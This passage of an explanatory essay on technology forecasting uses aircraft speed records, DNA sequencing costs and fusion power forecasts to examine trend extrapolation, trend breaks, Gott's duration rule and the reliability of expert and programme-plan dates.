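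It also left out money, the main thing that decided the date. In March 1948 a panel of civilian scientists told the US Defense Department that a satellite was clearly feasible but recommended waiting, because neither the Navy nor the Air Force had found a use that would justify the cost. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a missile built to carry a nuclear warhead, and had approved the missile's full development only in 1954. A forecaster in 1953 could not have predicted that decision from the past speeds of horses, trains and aeroplanes. The extended line was right because the Cold War gave governments a reason to pay for the next machine at about the right time.

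### Near-infinite speed by 1982

Stine thought the forecasters of 1953 had been proved right and that most people still extrapolated too timidly. He wrote that laymen expect progress to level off from today, while scientists expect it to continue at a constant slope. His own curve of speed bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale. He concluded that it would become vertical by 1982, and that even this might be too conservative.

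An exponential never becomes vertical, however fast it grows. A curve that does so at a fixed date has a different form, such as

speed = *c* / (1982 − year)ᵖ

where *c* and *p* are constants. As the years remaining run out, the denominator goes to zero and the speed to infinity. To see what this implies, take 30 mph in 1903 and 17,500 mph in late 1957, which make *p* about 5.4. Speed then doubles whenever the time left until 1982 shrinks by 12%. The curve gives about three quarters of a million miles an hour for 1970 and passes the speed of light in 1978.

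Stine admitted that he had no idea how a vehicle could go so fast. He reasoned that since the curve kept rising, a major scientific breakthrough had to be coming, probably within a few years, and suggested that it might be an anti-gravity machine. But an envelope rises because people invent new machines, so its past rise can make another invention seem likely but can't cause one. The speed of light was also a known limit, far firmer than the ones chipmakers kept getting past.

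Stine drew similar conclusions from other curves. He predicted that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun gives out, and that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. He criticized other writers for extending one curve while holding everything else constant. But extending all the curves together didn't help, because he let each one rise without asking what it would require or what would stop it.

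### Why the records stopped

Some of the reasons were physical. At a given altitude, drag grows roughly with the square of the speed and the power needed to overcome it with the cube, so flying twice as fast takes eight times the power. Pilots can escape some of this by climbing into thinner air, but heating is harder to avoid. Air that a fast aircraft brings to a stop reaches a temperature of about

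*T* × (1 + 0.2 × *M*²)

where *T* is the absolute temperature of the surrounding air and *M* is the Mach number. High up, where the air is at −56 °C, this gives 117 °C at Mach 2 and 334 °C at Mach 3. Aluminium is adequate at about Mach 2, the cruising speed of the Concorde airliner, but the SR-71 needed titanium. On the 4,520 mph flight, at Mach 6.7, the heat burned holes in the X-15 rocket aeroplane, which never flew again.

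Novick and Pardee used aircraft to illustrate how the factor limiting progress can change along a single curve. At lower speeds progress depends on engines, and at higher speeds on materials that can stand the heat. A forecaster who knows only how fast engines are improving may therefore extend the curve to speeds where progress depends on materials instead.

None of this made 2,193 mph an upper limit. The X-15 had already flown twice that fast, and in 2004 an uncrewed NASA aircraft with an air-breathing engine flew at nearly ten times the speed of sound, though only for about ten seconds. *The Coming Revolution in Jet Propulsion* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1963) reported that even the most conservative people in the engine industry expected the next generation of gas turbines to bring the biggest jump in performance yet, exceeding even the change from pistons to jets. Airlines did get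 much better engines, but they used them to burn less fuel and fly farther, and today's airliners cruise no faster than the Boeing 707 did in 1958.

Buyers had good reasons to stop paying for speed. A flight of 3,500 miles, roughly from London to New York, takes seven hours at 500 mph. Doubling the speed saves three and a half hours, doubling it again saves an hour and three quarters, and a third doubling saves less than an hour. Each doubling also makes the aircraft hotter and more expensive, and none of them shortens airport queues or the journey into town.

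Before any supersonic airliner had flown, Romberg, of Boeing, expected such aircraft to carry most long-haul traffic. Congress stopped funding Boeing's version in 1971. Britain and France built Concorde, but only 14 entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003. Noise was one obstacle, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land, which ruled out many of the routes where the speed would have been most valuable.

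Air forces lost interest for other reasons. A ballistic missile could deliver a warhead far faster than any bomber and without a crew, and satellites took over much of the work of spy planes, so research money moved to missiles and satellites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Propulsion* describes a decision to drop experimental work on hypersonic engines, meant for flight at more than about five times the speed of sound, and concentrate on rockets. It adds that the military might not accept the decision. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Aerospace Forecast of Technical Requirements* (1960) also judged that rocket engines already had enough thrust for short powered flights in space exploration, and that designers were turning towards reliability and simplicity.

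A forecast printed by Hetman shows how much demand matters, because it gets the physics right. It is a logistic curve for the speed of US combat aircraft, with orbital speed as the ceiling:

speed = 17,400 / (1 + 140 × exp(−0.0652 × years since 1920))

The formula gives 1,540 mph for 1960, almost exactly the jet record at the time, and 14,400 mph for 2020. The F-35, the main fighter the United States was buying in 2020, flies at about 1,200 mph. S-curves usually forecast better when the ceiling comes from outside the data, but here the physical ceiling was far above the economic one, so knowing it did not help. Hetman thought that borrowing growth curves from biology could be far-fetched.

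### Before extending an envelope

A forecaster can check whether a successor exists. In the made-up example, design C already performs half as well as design B in year 40, so an engineer could identify it. Rockets also existed in 1953, unlike Stine's anti-gravity machine. Ayres argued in 1987 that technically informed people had foreseen most major opportunities. He gave the telephone as an example, since Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers claiming it on the same day. If he was right, the absence of any plausible candidate is a reason to doubt that the curve will continue. By 2006 he had become doubtful about extrapolating economic growth because several of its past sources, such as the move from farms to cities, were largely exhausted in rich countries. He thought American growth might soon stop altogether. It has continued, so a list of exhausted sources can also mislead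 forecasters.

Forecasters need to check demand separately, because a working prototype does not show that anyone will order the finished product. Novick and Pardee suggested that forecasters could let demand determine which improvements came first, and allow for a plateau. That requires asking what the next doubling is worth to buyers. Chip buyers found each doubling worth paying for over several decades, but buyers of passenger aircraft no longer did by the 1970s.

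The measure also has to mean the same thing for every design. The speed curve would climb again if it included NASA's Parker Solar Probe, which reached about 430,000 mph in December 2024, but the probe gained most of its speed by falling towards the Sun, which is no use for passenger aircraft or bombers. Even for a single kind of machine, one forecaster may plot the first brief test and another the first model in regular service. Novick and Pardee listed the stages at which a level of performance might count as achieved, from a calculation showing that it breaks no law of physics to a product that makes a profit. They often preferred the stage at which enough full-scale tests had succeeded for a designer to rely on the technology. Supersonic passenger flight was well past that stage when Concorde entered service, but it never became the usual way to cross an ocean.

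## Trend breaks and how long a trend lasts

An envelope curve smooths over the moments when one design replaces another. Such a switch can change the rate of improvement within months, and a forecaster who fits a line to the years just before or just after it will be badly wrong. A lasting change in that rate is called a trend break. DNA sequencing had a sharp one in 2008, which is well documented because the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) spent two decades collecting costs from the laboratories it funded.

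### Two ways to read DNA

Until 2007 those laboratories mostly used a method that the British chemist Frederick Sanger had invented in the 1970s. An enzyme copies a piece of DNA many times, and each copy stops at a random point, on a letter that carries a coloured dye. The machine sorts the copies by length in a hair-thin tube, and a detector reads the sequence from the order of the colours. Each tube reads one piece at a time, about 500 to 600 letters long, and a large machine had 96 tubes. The massively parallel machines that came next hold millions of short pieces on a glass surface (a flow cell) and copy them all simultaneously, while a camera photographs the whole surface after each letter is added. They read only 75 to 150 letters of each piece, but a large flow cell from Illumina, the market leader, now yields 52 billion reads, according to *Implementing whole genome and transcriptome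 sequencing for cancer patients in routine healthcare* (Altbürger, Menzel and colleagues, 2026).

### Carlson's early curve

In 2000 the physicist Rob Carlson began gathering figures on how fast sequencing was improving. Few existed, so he phoned laboratories and searched journals and technical notes. When he submitted the results for publication, a reviewer objected that they knew of no data suggesting exponential improvement, although the paper contained such data. It came out in 2003 as *The Pace and Proliferation of Biological Technologies*. Carlson compared sequencing with Moore's law, wrote cautiously of the "appearance" of exponential progress, and gave reasons why the trends might or might not continue. He is nonetheless associated with the prediction that sequencing would improve at least as fast as Moore's law.

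Carlson's early data did not show clearly whether DNA sequencing productivity was growing faster or slower than Moore's law. He measured productivity as the number of DNA letters one person could read in a day, and had four readings from before 2000, rising from 25,600 in 1986 to 576,000 in 1999. Productivity doubled every 2.9 years over the whole period, slower than Moore's law, but every 19 months from 1994 to 1999, faster than Moore's law. Extending the slower rate gives 8 million letters a day in 2010, and extending the faster one gives 77 million. Carlson's later figure for 2010 is 17 billion. He never treated the trend as certain, but these extrapolations show how little the older machines' record revealed about the newer ones.

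### The official record

NHGRI calculated the cost of a genome from the cost of reading a million letters, a megabase:

cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × coverage

The 3,000 is the approximate size of the human genome in megabases. Coverage is the number of times the machines read each letter on average, which has to be higher for short reads because they are harder to piece together. NHGRI assumed 6-fold coverage for Sanger machines and 30-fold for most of their successors. The figures below come from the institute's dataset, most of which Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, reprint:

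| Date | Cost per megabase | Cost per genome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $5,292 | $95,263,072 |
| October 2007 | $397 | $7,147,571 |
| January 2008 | $102 | $3,063,820 |
| October 2008 | $3.81 | $342,502 |
| January 2010 | $0.52 | $46,774 |
| January 2012 | $0.09 | $7,666 |
| October 2012 | $0.07 | $6,618 |
| April 2015 | $0.05 | $4,211 |
| July 2015 | $0.015 | $1,363 |
| May 2022 | $0.006 | $525 |

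The last figure is Komadina's for 2022, from *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*. Wetterstrand and LoTempio give $562 for that month, but their cost-per-genome column appears to be shifted by three rows from 2016 onward.

The size of the break depends on the measure. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost per megabase fell by a factor of 26, but the cost per genome fell only by a factor of 5, because the new machines had to read each letter five times as often. The date of the break also depends partly on how the costs were recorded. The first massively parallel machines appeared in 2005, and laboratories began reporting which machines they had to NHGRI that year, but the cost series includes the new machines only from January 2008.

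Most of these prices are estimates rather than amounts anyone paid for a genome. Until 2009 the laboratories mainly sequenced other things, and NHGRI calculated what a human-sized genome would have cost at each quarter's rates. Its estimate for October 2005 was $13.8 million. The dog genome, which is about as large, cost about $30 million over its whole project.

Sequencing costs fell quickly until early 2012 and then slowed. In mid-2015 they dropped by two thirds in one quarter, when laboratories began using Illumina's HiSeq X Ten. Wetterstrand and LoTempio note that its chemistry was largely unchanged and that the saving came from running many instruments in parallel. That drop accounts for nearly half of the decline between October 2012 and May 2022 on a logarithmic scale. It could be a trend break or a lucky jump within a slow trend.

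Moore's law, in the version NHGRI used for comparison, halves costs every 24 months. Sequencing costs halved every 20 months before 2008 and about every six months from 2008 to 2012. In 2009 the physician Alan Guttmacher told a conference, "We have put Moore's law to shame", as November (2018) recounts in *More than Moore's Mores*. Since October 2012 the halving time has averaged 31 months. The prediction attached to Carlson's name therefore held for about a decade after 2001 and failed over the next one. Even so, the early drop was so large that sequencing in 2022 still cost far less than the $74,000 that Moore's law would have predicted from the 2001 cost.

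### Prices since 2022

The official series has not continued. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain that NHGRI's projects have spread across many research groups, whose machines vary too much for one curve to represent. In an archived copy from August 2026, the data in Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) still end in 2022.

Most of the figures that have made headlines since then are manufacturers' list prices. Illumina's *Leadership perspectives* (2025) put the price of a genome at around $200 in August 2025, down from $1,000 in 2015, a fall of about 15% a year. Competitors have offered lower prices. Element Biosciences announced a $100 genome in February 2026, according to Human Progress' *San Diego Startup Goes Toe to Toe with Gene Sequencing Giant Illumina* (2026). Ultima Genomics was offering one for $80 at about the same time, according to SanDiegOmics'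 *Element Joins the High-Throughput Market with the VITARI Platform*, and announced a $60 genome in October (Ultima Genomics, 2026).

These prices do not represent a ninefold fall from NHGRI's $525, because that figure included labour, equipment and overheads. According to *Next‐Generation Sequencing in Infectious‐Disease Diagnostics*, headline prices assume sequencing at large scale and usually leave out sample preparation, data storage and interpretation. The machine's cost per genome depends heavily on how much it is used. Ultima's largest machine costs $1.25 million and can read over 60,000 genomes a year, according to The Scientist's *Ultima Genomics Introduces the Next Generation of Sequencing at Scale*. If a laboratory writes off the machine over three years, as NHGRI did, it adds $7 to each genome at full capacity. At 2,000 genomes a year it adds $208, more than three times the advertised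 price of the genome.

Hospitals pay far more for a complete test. *The cost and cost-effectiveness of whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing* (McElwee, Sansom and colleagues, 2026) reports detailed estimates of about £2,100 to £4,400 per genome in 2024 prices, although the studies date from 2024 or earlier. Altbürger and colleagues calculated that German hospitals spend €3,430 to €7,610 on sequencing for each cancer patient, before tax and overheads. That pays for more than one ordinary genome, because the laboratory sequences the tumour at 100-fold coverage, the patient's healthy DNA at 30-fold, and the tumour's RNA.

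The same study shows why a laboratory may pay more than the list price even for the sequencing itself. The flow cell costs €2,060 per patient, or about €475 for each 30-fold genome. But preserved tumour tissue yields so many short or unusable reads that only 44% of the sequenced letters count. If all of them counted, the flow cell would cost about €210 per genome, close to Illumina's $200.

Consumers can now have their genomes sequenced for much less than these hospital costs. In August 2026, Human Longevity (2026) began selling what it calls clinical-grade sequencing for $599. A forecaster still has to decide which cost to follow. A fall in the list price from $200 to $60 saves $140, about 4% of the cost of a $3,400 clinical test.

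*DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (synthesis.cc, 2025) finds that sequencing productivity has recently grown much faster than Moore's law. An earlier Ultima machine needs only about an hour of a person's time to start a run, so the number of DNA letters read per person can rise quickly while the cost of chemicals for each genome falls slowly.

### Two forecasts for 2022

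A forecaster at the end of 2007 had six years of steady official data. From September 2001 to October 2007, a period of 6.08 years, the cost per genome fell by a factor of 13.3. The natural logarithm of 13.3 is 2.59, and dividing it by 6.08 gives a decline of 0.4257 a year on the logarithmic scale, or about 35%. May 2022 was 14.58 years away, so the forecast is

$7,147,571 × exp(−0.4257 × 14.58) ≈ $14,400

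The official figure was $525, so this forecast was 27 times too high.

Now suppose the forecaster had waited until the end of 2012 and used only data from the new machines. From January 2008 to October 2012, a period of 4.75 years, the cost fell by a factor of 463. That is a decline of 1.292 a year on the logarithmic scale, or 73%. With 9.58 years to go, the forecast is

$6,618 × exp(−1.292 × 9.58) ≈ $0.03

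On this forecast, sequencing a human genome would have cost three cents, about 19,000 times less than it actually did. If the data stop in January 2012, before the slowdown, the forecast is a seventh of a cent. The later forecast used newer data and covered five fewer years, but it was much less accurate.

Measured in years, though, the two errors are about equal. The line from 2007 reaches $525 in early 2030, nearly eight years late, and the line from 2012 reaches it in autumn 2014, nearly eight years early.

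Farmer and Lafond's corrected error bars would not have given much protection. Calculated from the 2001–2007 data, they give a 95% range of about $350,000 to $4 million for January 2012, when the official cost was $7,666. For May 2022 they give about $530 to $390,000, and the outcome was only just outside that range. It came that close by luck, because the slowdown after 2012 partly cancelled the break of 2008.

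A forecaster in October 2012 had other choices of slope:

| Rate applied from October 2012 | Fall per year | Forecast for May 2022 | Actual cost was higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2008–2012 | 73% | $0.03 | × 19,000 |
| Average of 2001–2012 | 58% | $1.68 | × 310 |
| Average of 2001–2007 | 35% | $112 | × 4.7 |

The oldest slope gave the best forecast. The fast stretch included a one-time switch from one kind of machine to another, and early gains as laboratories learned to use the new machines. A sensible forecaster would start from the new, lower cost but wouldn't expect it to keep falling as fast as it did during the switch. There were signs of a slowdown by 2012, since the cost had fallen ninefold in the first nine months of the stretch but only 14% in the last nine.

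This is only one technology, so I would not treat it as a general rule. A forecaster who returned to the old slope after a lasting break would be too pessimistic.

 That leaves the question of how long any given stretch is likely to last.

### The duration rule

One rule answers it from nothing but the trend's age. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a version in 1993, and many people know it as Lindy's law. If a trend has lasted *a* years so far, then

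P(it lasts at least *t* more years) = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

The derivation assumes that we observe the trend at a random moment in its life. If its unknown total lifespan is *T*, the fraction of its life that has passed, *a*/*T*, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For the trend to last at least *t* more years, *T* must be at least *a* + *t*, so the fraction must be at most *a*/(*a* + *t*). Because all values of the fraction are equally likely, the probability of this is also *a*/(*a* + *t*).

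Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applied the rule in 2026 to the rapid improvement of AI. Counted from 2019, the trend was seven years old, so the rule gave it a 7/9 chance, or 78%, of lasting at least two more years.

Alexander also wrote that one might expect the trend to last another seven years "on average". Seven years is the median, because the rule gives a chance of 7/(7 + 7), or one half, that the trend lasts at least that long. The mean is infinite, because the probability of lasting longer falls too slowly as the number of years increases. The rule gives a 10% chance of at least 63 more years and a 1% chance of at least 693. If every trend had to stop within 63 more years, the mean would be 16 years. With a limit of 693 years it would be 32, and it would keep growing without bound as the limit rose.

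### The rule and the sequencing record

The sequencing series contains two stretches with a clear end, the steady fall that began in or before 2001 and the fast one from 2008 to early 2012:

| Date of the forecast | Age of the trend | Even chance of lasting until | Break |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | 2 years | September 2005 | January 2008 |
| September 2006 | 5 years | September 2011 | January 2008 |
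| January 2009 | 1 year | January 2010 | Early 2012 |
| January 2010 | 2 years | January 2012 | Early 2012 |
| January 2011 | 3 years | January 2014 | Early 2012 |

The rule's median end date is too early in the first half of a trend's life and too late in the second half. Someone who applied the rule at regular intervals throughout that life would therefore find that the trend outlasted the median half the time. This agreement with the rule is not evidence that the rule is useful, because it occurs with every trend that ends.

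A better test is whether the rule would have improved the two forecasts for 2022. In October 2007 the official record was 6.1 years old, and the rule gives a 29% chance that the trend would survive until May 2022. In October 2012, counting the trend's age from January 2008, it gives 33%. Both probabilities are low enough to be a good reason for caution about extending the line that far. However, the rule doesn't predict what happens after a break. Costs fell faster after 2008 and more slowly after 2012, and a forecaster would have needed to know which to expect. Alexander's 22% has the same limitation, since it covers both speed-ups and slowdowns.

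The 33% chance of a three-cent genome is also much too high, because the chemicals, the machine and the technician's time would all have had to become almost free.

### Choosing the start, and knowing the cause

The answer depends heavily on when the trend began, which is often a matter of opinion. A forecaster in 2007 who counted from 1986, when Carlson's productivity figures begin, would have given the trend about a 60% chance of reaching 2022, twice the figure based on the official record. Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible start for the AI trend, which would lower his 22% to 18%. Someone who thought the pace last changed two years ago would get 50%.

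People usually notice a trend only after it has produced several years of striking results, so they rarely look at it at a random moment. If nobody would have asked about a trend in its first three years, the moment of asking can be treated as random only within the years after that. The chance that a trend of age *a* lasts another *t* years then becomes (*a* − 3)/(*a* − 3 + *t*). For a seven-year-old trend, the chance that it ends within two years rises from 22% to 33%.

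The derivation holds for a large collection of trends, each observed at a random moment. Applying it to a single trend of known age also requires that we know nothing about how long such trends usually last. For example, the rule gives a 90-year-old person an even chance of reaching 180, which we reject because we know how long people live.

Knowing the cause of a coming break can make the rule irrelevant. By 2007 the new sequencing machines were already on the market. According to Illumina, sequencing a genome on an early one cost around $1 million when the official figure was still above $7 million. A forecaster could have learned more about the coming break by calling a laboratory than from the age of the trend. The slowdown of 2012 was harder to foresee. Weak competition may have contributed, since Illumina's machines soon dominated and NHGRI stopped tracking two rival types at the start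 of 2013. Carlson has warned that prices can even rise when competition weakens, although his warning was mainly about the business of making DNA.

Alexander accepts most of this. He recommends the rule only for processes the forecaster doesn't understand, and says the best way to predict a trend's end is to understand what drives it. He challenges people who are sure a trend will soon stop but offer neither a model of its causes nor a reason to depart from the rule. The challenge is reasonable, and it applies equally to people who are sure a trend will continue.

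A forecaster who lacks a full model of a technology can still estimate the chance of a trend break by counting past ones. The official sequencing record covers 20.7 years and contains two breaks, or three if the drop of 2015 counts. If breaks arrive at random at that rate, the chance of one in any two-year period is 18% with two past breaks or 25% with three, however long the current trend has lasted. These figures happen to be close to Alexander's, but they rest on two or three events in a single technology. Better estimates would require counting breaks across many technologies, including those whose trends broke too early for anyone to have kept a record.

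## Expert dates and programme plans

Trend lines and duration rules need a record of improvement, which doesn't exist for fusion electricity. No fusion plant has sold power. Forecasters have instead relied on the plans of government programmes and on dates from researchers, who began giving them in the 1950s. Those dates slipped so regularly that fusion became known as the technology that is always 30 years away. Chipmakers and geneticists also set targets during those decades, and they met many of them.

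### What a reactor has to achieve

Fusion researchers do have a good measure of laboratory progress. Most reactor designs would burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen whose nuclei fuse to produce a helium nucleus and a neutron. The neutron escapes with four fifths of the energy, while the helium nucleus can stay in the fuel and keep it hot.

John Lawson's criterion compares this self-heating with the fuel's heat losses. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, derive it in steps. The first loss is radiation. Self-heating and radiation both grow with the square of the density, so density cancels out, and below about 50 million °C the fuel radiates more heat than it makes, however dense it is. The second loss is leakage. If *n* is the number of nuclei per cubic metre and *T* the temperature in units of energy, a cubic metre of fuel holds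 3*nT* of heat. It leaks this heat at a rate of 3*nT*/*τ*, where *τ* is the confinement time. Leaving radiation aside, self-heating balances the leak when

*n*² × *R* × *E* / 4 = 3*nT* / *τ*

Here *R* measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature, and *E* is the energy of one helium nucleus. Rearranging gives

*n* × *T* × *τ* = 12*T*² / (*R* × *E*)

The left side is the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time. Between about 100 and 250 million °C, *R* grows roughly as fast as *T*², so the right side stays close to 3 × 10²¹ kiloelectronvolt (keV) seconds per cubic metre. A temperature of 1 keV corresponds to 11.6 million °C. Fuel with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre at 15 keV would have to hold its heat for two seconds.

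Fuel that reaches this point has ignited and needs no outside heating. A power plant can work without ignition if its gain is high enough. Gain is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel, so a gain of 1 is breakeven. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical plant needs a gain of at least 20 if magnets confine the fuel and at least 100 if lasers compress it, because a plant loses energy in its heating equipment and its turbines.

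The most successful magnetic machines have been tokamaks, ring-shaped chambers of Soviet design. The table takes its triple products from Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*:

| Tokamak | Year | Triple product | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-3, Moscow | 1969 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | – |
| Alcator A, MIT | 1978 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 11 months |
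| Alcator C, MIT | 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 years |
| JET, Britain | 1991 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 3 years |
| TFTR, Princeton | 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 9 years |
| ITER, France (projected) | 2039 | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 14 years |

From 1969 to 1995 the record doubled every 20 months on average, faster than Moore's law, and supporters of fusion like to make that comparison. At that rate, a tokamak would have reached ITER's planned level in 2000. But most of the gain came in the first nine years, and progress had slowed by the early 1980s. No tokamak in Wurzel and Hsu's tables has beaten TFTR's record since.

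The triple product is also a flawed measure of progress because density and confinement time can compensate for each other, but nothing can compensate for a low temperature. Alcator A reached its record triple product at 0.8 keV, far too cold for a reactor. TFTR reached its record at 43 keV, which is above the best range, and JET came closer to breakeven in 1997 with a triple product about 40% lower than TFTR's.

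IFP's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a history from an American think tank, raises another objection to the comparison with Moore's law. Fusion is still below its threshold, and technologies at that stage usually improve much faster than chips do. Marconi's radio range grew from 30 feet to 2,100 miles in seven years, doubling every four to five months. The power of fission reactors rose from half a watt in 1942 to ten million watts in 1954, doubling every six months. By that standard, fusion has progressed slowly from the start, apart from the burst in the 1970s.

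### Dates from the people building it

When the American programme began in 1951, the Princeton physicist Lyman Spitzer expected to know within four years whether controlled fusion was possible and, if it was, to have a prototype reactor running within a decade.

The best-known early date came from the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva in 1955. He predicted that within two decades "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner", as Gateway House quotes him. Scientific American counted this among the major surprises of the conference. Time magazine took him to mean useful electric power by 1975, and reported that some scientists found this highly optimistic while Bhabha insisted he was being conservative. When a journalist asked him at the next conference how long it would now take, he kept to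 his original date and answered "Twenty minus two", according to Modern Power Systems.

Whether Bhabha was wrong depends on which version of his forecast is judged. The IAEA, the UN's atomic agency, has argued that it came true "in some sense", because within 20 years researchers using tokamaks had confined a plasma (a gas hot enough for its atoms to lose their electrons) at 1 keV and detected neutrons from it. That reading is generous, because at 1 keV the fuel is less than a quarter as hot as it must be to make more heat than it radiates, and Bhabha had gone on to promise an end to the world's energy problems.

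In February 1968 the MIT engineer David Rose said full-scale development could begin within five years, with power on the grid 20 to 30 years after that. Temming, in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*, reprints the forecast. Counting from 1973, it gives 1993 to 2003. Later dates came from official bodies:

| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Expected | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
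| Spitzer | 1951 | Prototype reactor | 1961 | 10 |
| Bhabha | 1955 | Controlled fusion energy | 1975 | 20 |
| Rose | 1968 | Power on the grid | 1993–2003 | 25–35 |
| US Congress | 1980 | Demonstration reactor | 2000 | 20 |
| US review panel | 1995 | Demonstration reactor | 2025 | 30 |

All five dates have passed. The fusion researchers became more cautious over time, but their forecasts were still too optimistic. Experts don't always err in that direction, though. Wilbur Wright was too pessimistic when he predicted that human flight was 50 years away.

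The goals in the last two rows depended on funding. Congress passed a law calling for the reactor but never provided the money. The American Institute of Physics reported at the time that the 1995 panel thought its goal reasonable if the necessary funds were available. The plan it reviewed needed $366 million in 1996 and $860 million a year by the early 2000s. Congress cut the budget by about $100 million in 1996, so the funding condition went unmet almost from the start.

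### The plan with five dates

The most careful of these conditional forecasts is ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). ERDA, the US energy research agency of the time, recognized that others would decide how much money it got. Instead of choosing a date, its planners described five levels of effort, which they called Logics, and gave each a date for the first demonstration reactor:

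| Logic | Effort | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978 (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | – |
| II | Moderate growth, one project after another | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

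Up to a point, faster programmes cost less because they had fewer years of salaries and running costs. Only Logic V, which involved building more machines in parallel, cost much more.

The planners also allowed for uncertain physics. Under Logic III, good results by 1979 would bring the tokamak reactor forward to 1995, and mediocre ones would delay it to 2005. Poor results would lead to a reassessment, with no date set for the reactor. Apart from that last case, they expected physics to move the date by about ten years, and funding to determine whether the reactor came as early as 1990 or never.

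American fusion funding peaked in 1984 at $468.5 million, by IFP's figures, or about $320 million in 1978 prices. This was roughly half of what Logic III required that year. Spending then fell below the level of Logic I, which people in the field now call "fusion never". Stephen Dean, who had chaired the planning committee, wrote in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2005) that after TFTR the country never built another major machine of the kind the plan called for.

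Nobody can therefore score the dates for Logics II to V. The forecast for Logic I has been right so far, but "perhaps never" is hard to get wrong. To turn such a plan into an ordinary forecast, a reader needs two further numbers:

P(reactor by the date) = P(funding arrives) × P(reactor works by then, given the funding)

If the funding had a 30% chance of coming through and the engineering a 50% chance of succeeding, the reactor had a 15% chance. ERDA gave neither probability, and said it could not quantify how the risk differed between the Logics. The engineering probability is easy to overestimate. Logic III called for three large machines after TFTR, each starting when the one before it was finished. If each had an 80% chance of succeeding on schedule, there was only a 51% chance that all three would.

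One part of the plan, TFTR, did receive its planned funding. ERDA expected it to start in mid-1981, and it produced its first plasma in 1982. Princeton had designed it to break even (a gain of 1), but its gain was about 0.3 when it reached its highest power in 1994.

### Forty-five statements about fusion

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the joke on data. They collected 45 publications from the mid-1980s to 2022 that mention how far away fusion is, and sorted the figures into those for a first demonstration plant and those for a commercial one. They concluded that scientists had put fusion 19.3 years away three decades earlier, 28.3 years away two decades earlier and 27.8 years away one decade earlier, and now put it 17.8 years away. Adding each distance to its year gives the date people were expecting:

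| Year | Years away | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

In these figures, the expected date slipped by almost 30 years between 1992 and 2012 and then stopped slipping. This would be important if true, but the data are too weak to establish it.

The four numbers match points on a curve that Takeda and colleagues fitted to the statements about demonstration plants, not the average of the statements in each decade. Those averages are 28.5 years in the 2000s, 27.8 in the 2010s and 18.8 from 2020 to 2022. There are no statements from the 1990s, so the figure of 19.3 for 1992 comes from the curve's path between one statement from 1989 and another from 2000.

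Takeda and colleagues also fitted straight lines, in which the expected wait falls by 2.5 years per decade for demonstration plants and 4.3 for commercial ones. One sentence in the paper swaps the two slopes, but the table and the next sentence give them correctly. Neither slope is statistically significant. If the expected wait had not changed, chance would produce slopes at least this large about 21% and 17% of the time. Even at face value the slopes are not very encouraging, since the wait for a fixed date would fall by ten years per decade.

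The curved fits are significant, but many of the data points are not forecasts. Of the 26 figures for commercial plants, 11 come from sentences that repeat the joke or a close variant of it. Another comes from a description of a book written to "dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away", which was recorded as a forecast of 50 years. Takeda and colleagues defend this by arguing that writers can choose which version of the joke to quote, so their choice reflects their mood. But the joke itself has changed over time, and the rise and fall in the curve for commercial plants partly follows those changes. In this collection, the number in the joke is 25 or 30 years in 1986, 50 from 1996 to 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 from 2018.

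Several of the recent statements repeat official targets, such as a British plant by 2040 and an American pilot plant by the same year, or the hopes of companies seeking investors. The statements agree partly because they share sources. The official targets also depend on funding, as ERDA's did.

### Missing money or harder physics

Many fusion researchers blame the slipping dates on too little funding. Paz-Soldan argues in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that governments funded the work at a "sub-critical" level for much of that time, and that budgets followed the price of oil. American budgets support the second point. Funding rose from $33 million in 1972 to $166 million in 1976, according to *Starpower*, a report for Congress, and the 1973 oil shock came during that rise. The cuts came after oil prices collapsed in the 1980s.

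The other explanation is that plasma behaved much worse than anyone expected. Spitzer had treated it as independent particles. His first machine reached only about half the temperature he had planned and lost its plasma far faster than theory predicted. Richard Post, a physicist at Livermore, described the problem in *Fusion* (Post 1971). In the simplest theory, doubling the magnetic field makes particles take four times as long to leak out, and hotter plasma leaks more slowly. Experiments in ring-shaped machines seemed instead to follow a rule proposed by the physicist David Bohm, under which doubling the field only doubles the time and hotter plasma leaks faster. A reactor needs extremely hot plasma, so Bohm's rule made one look almost hopeless. The T-3 tokamak made researchers more hopeful by confining plasma far better than the rule predicted.

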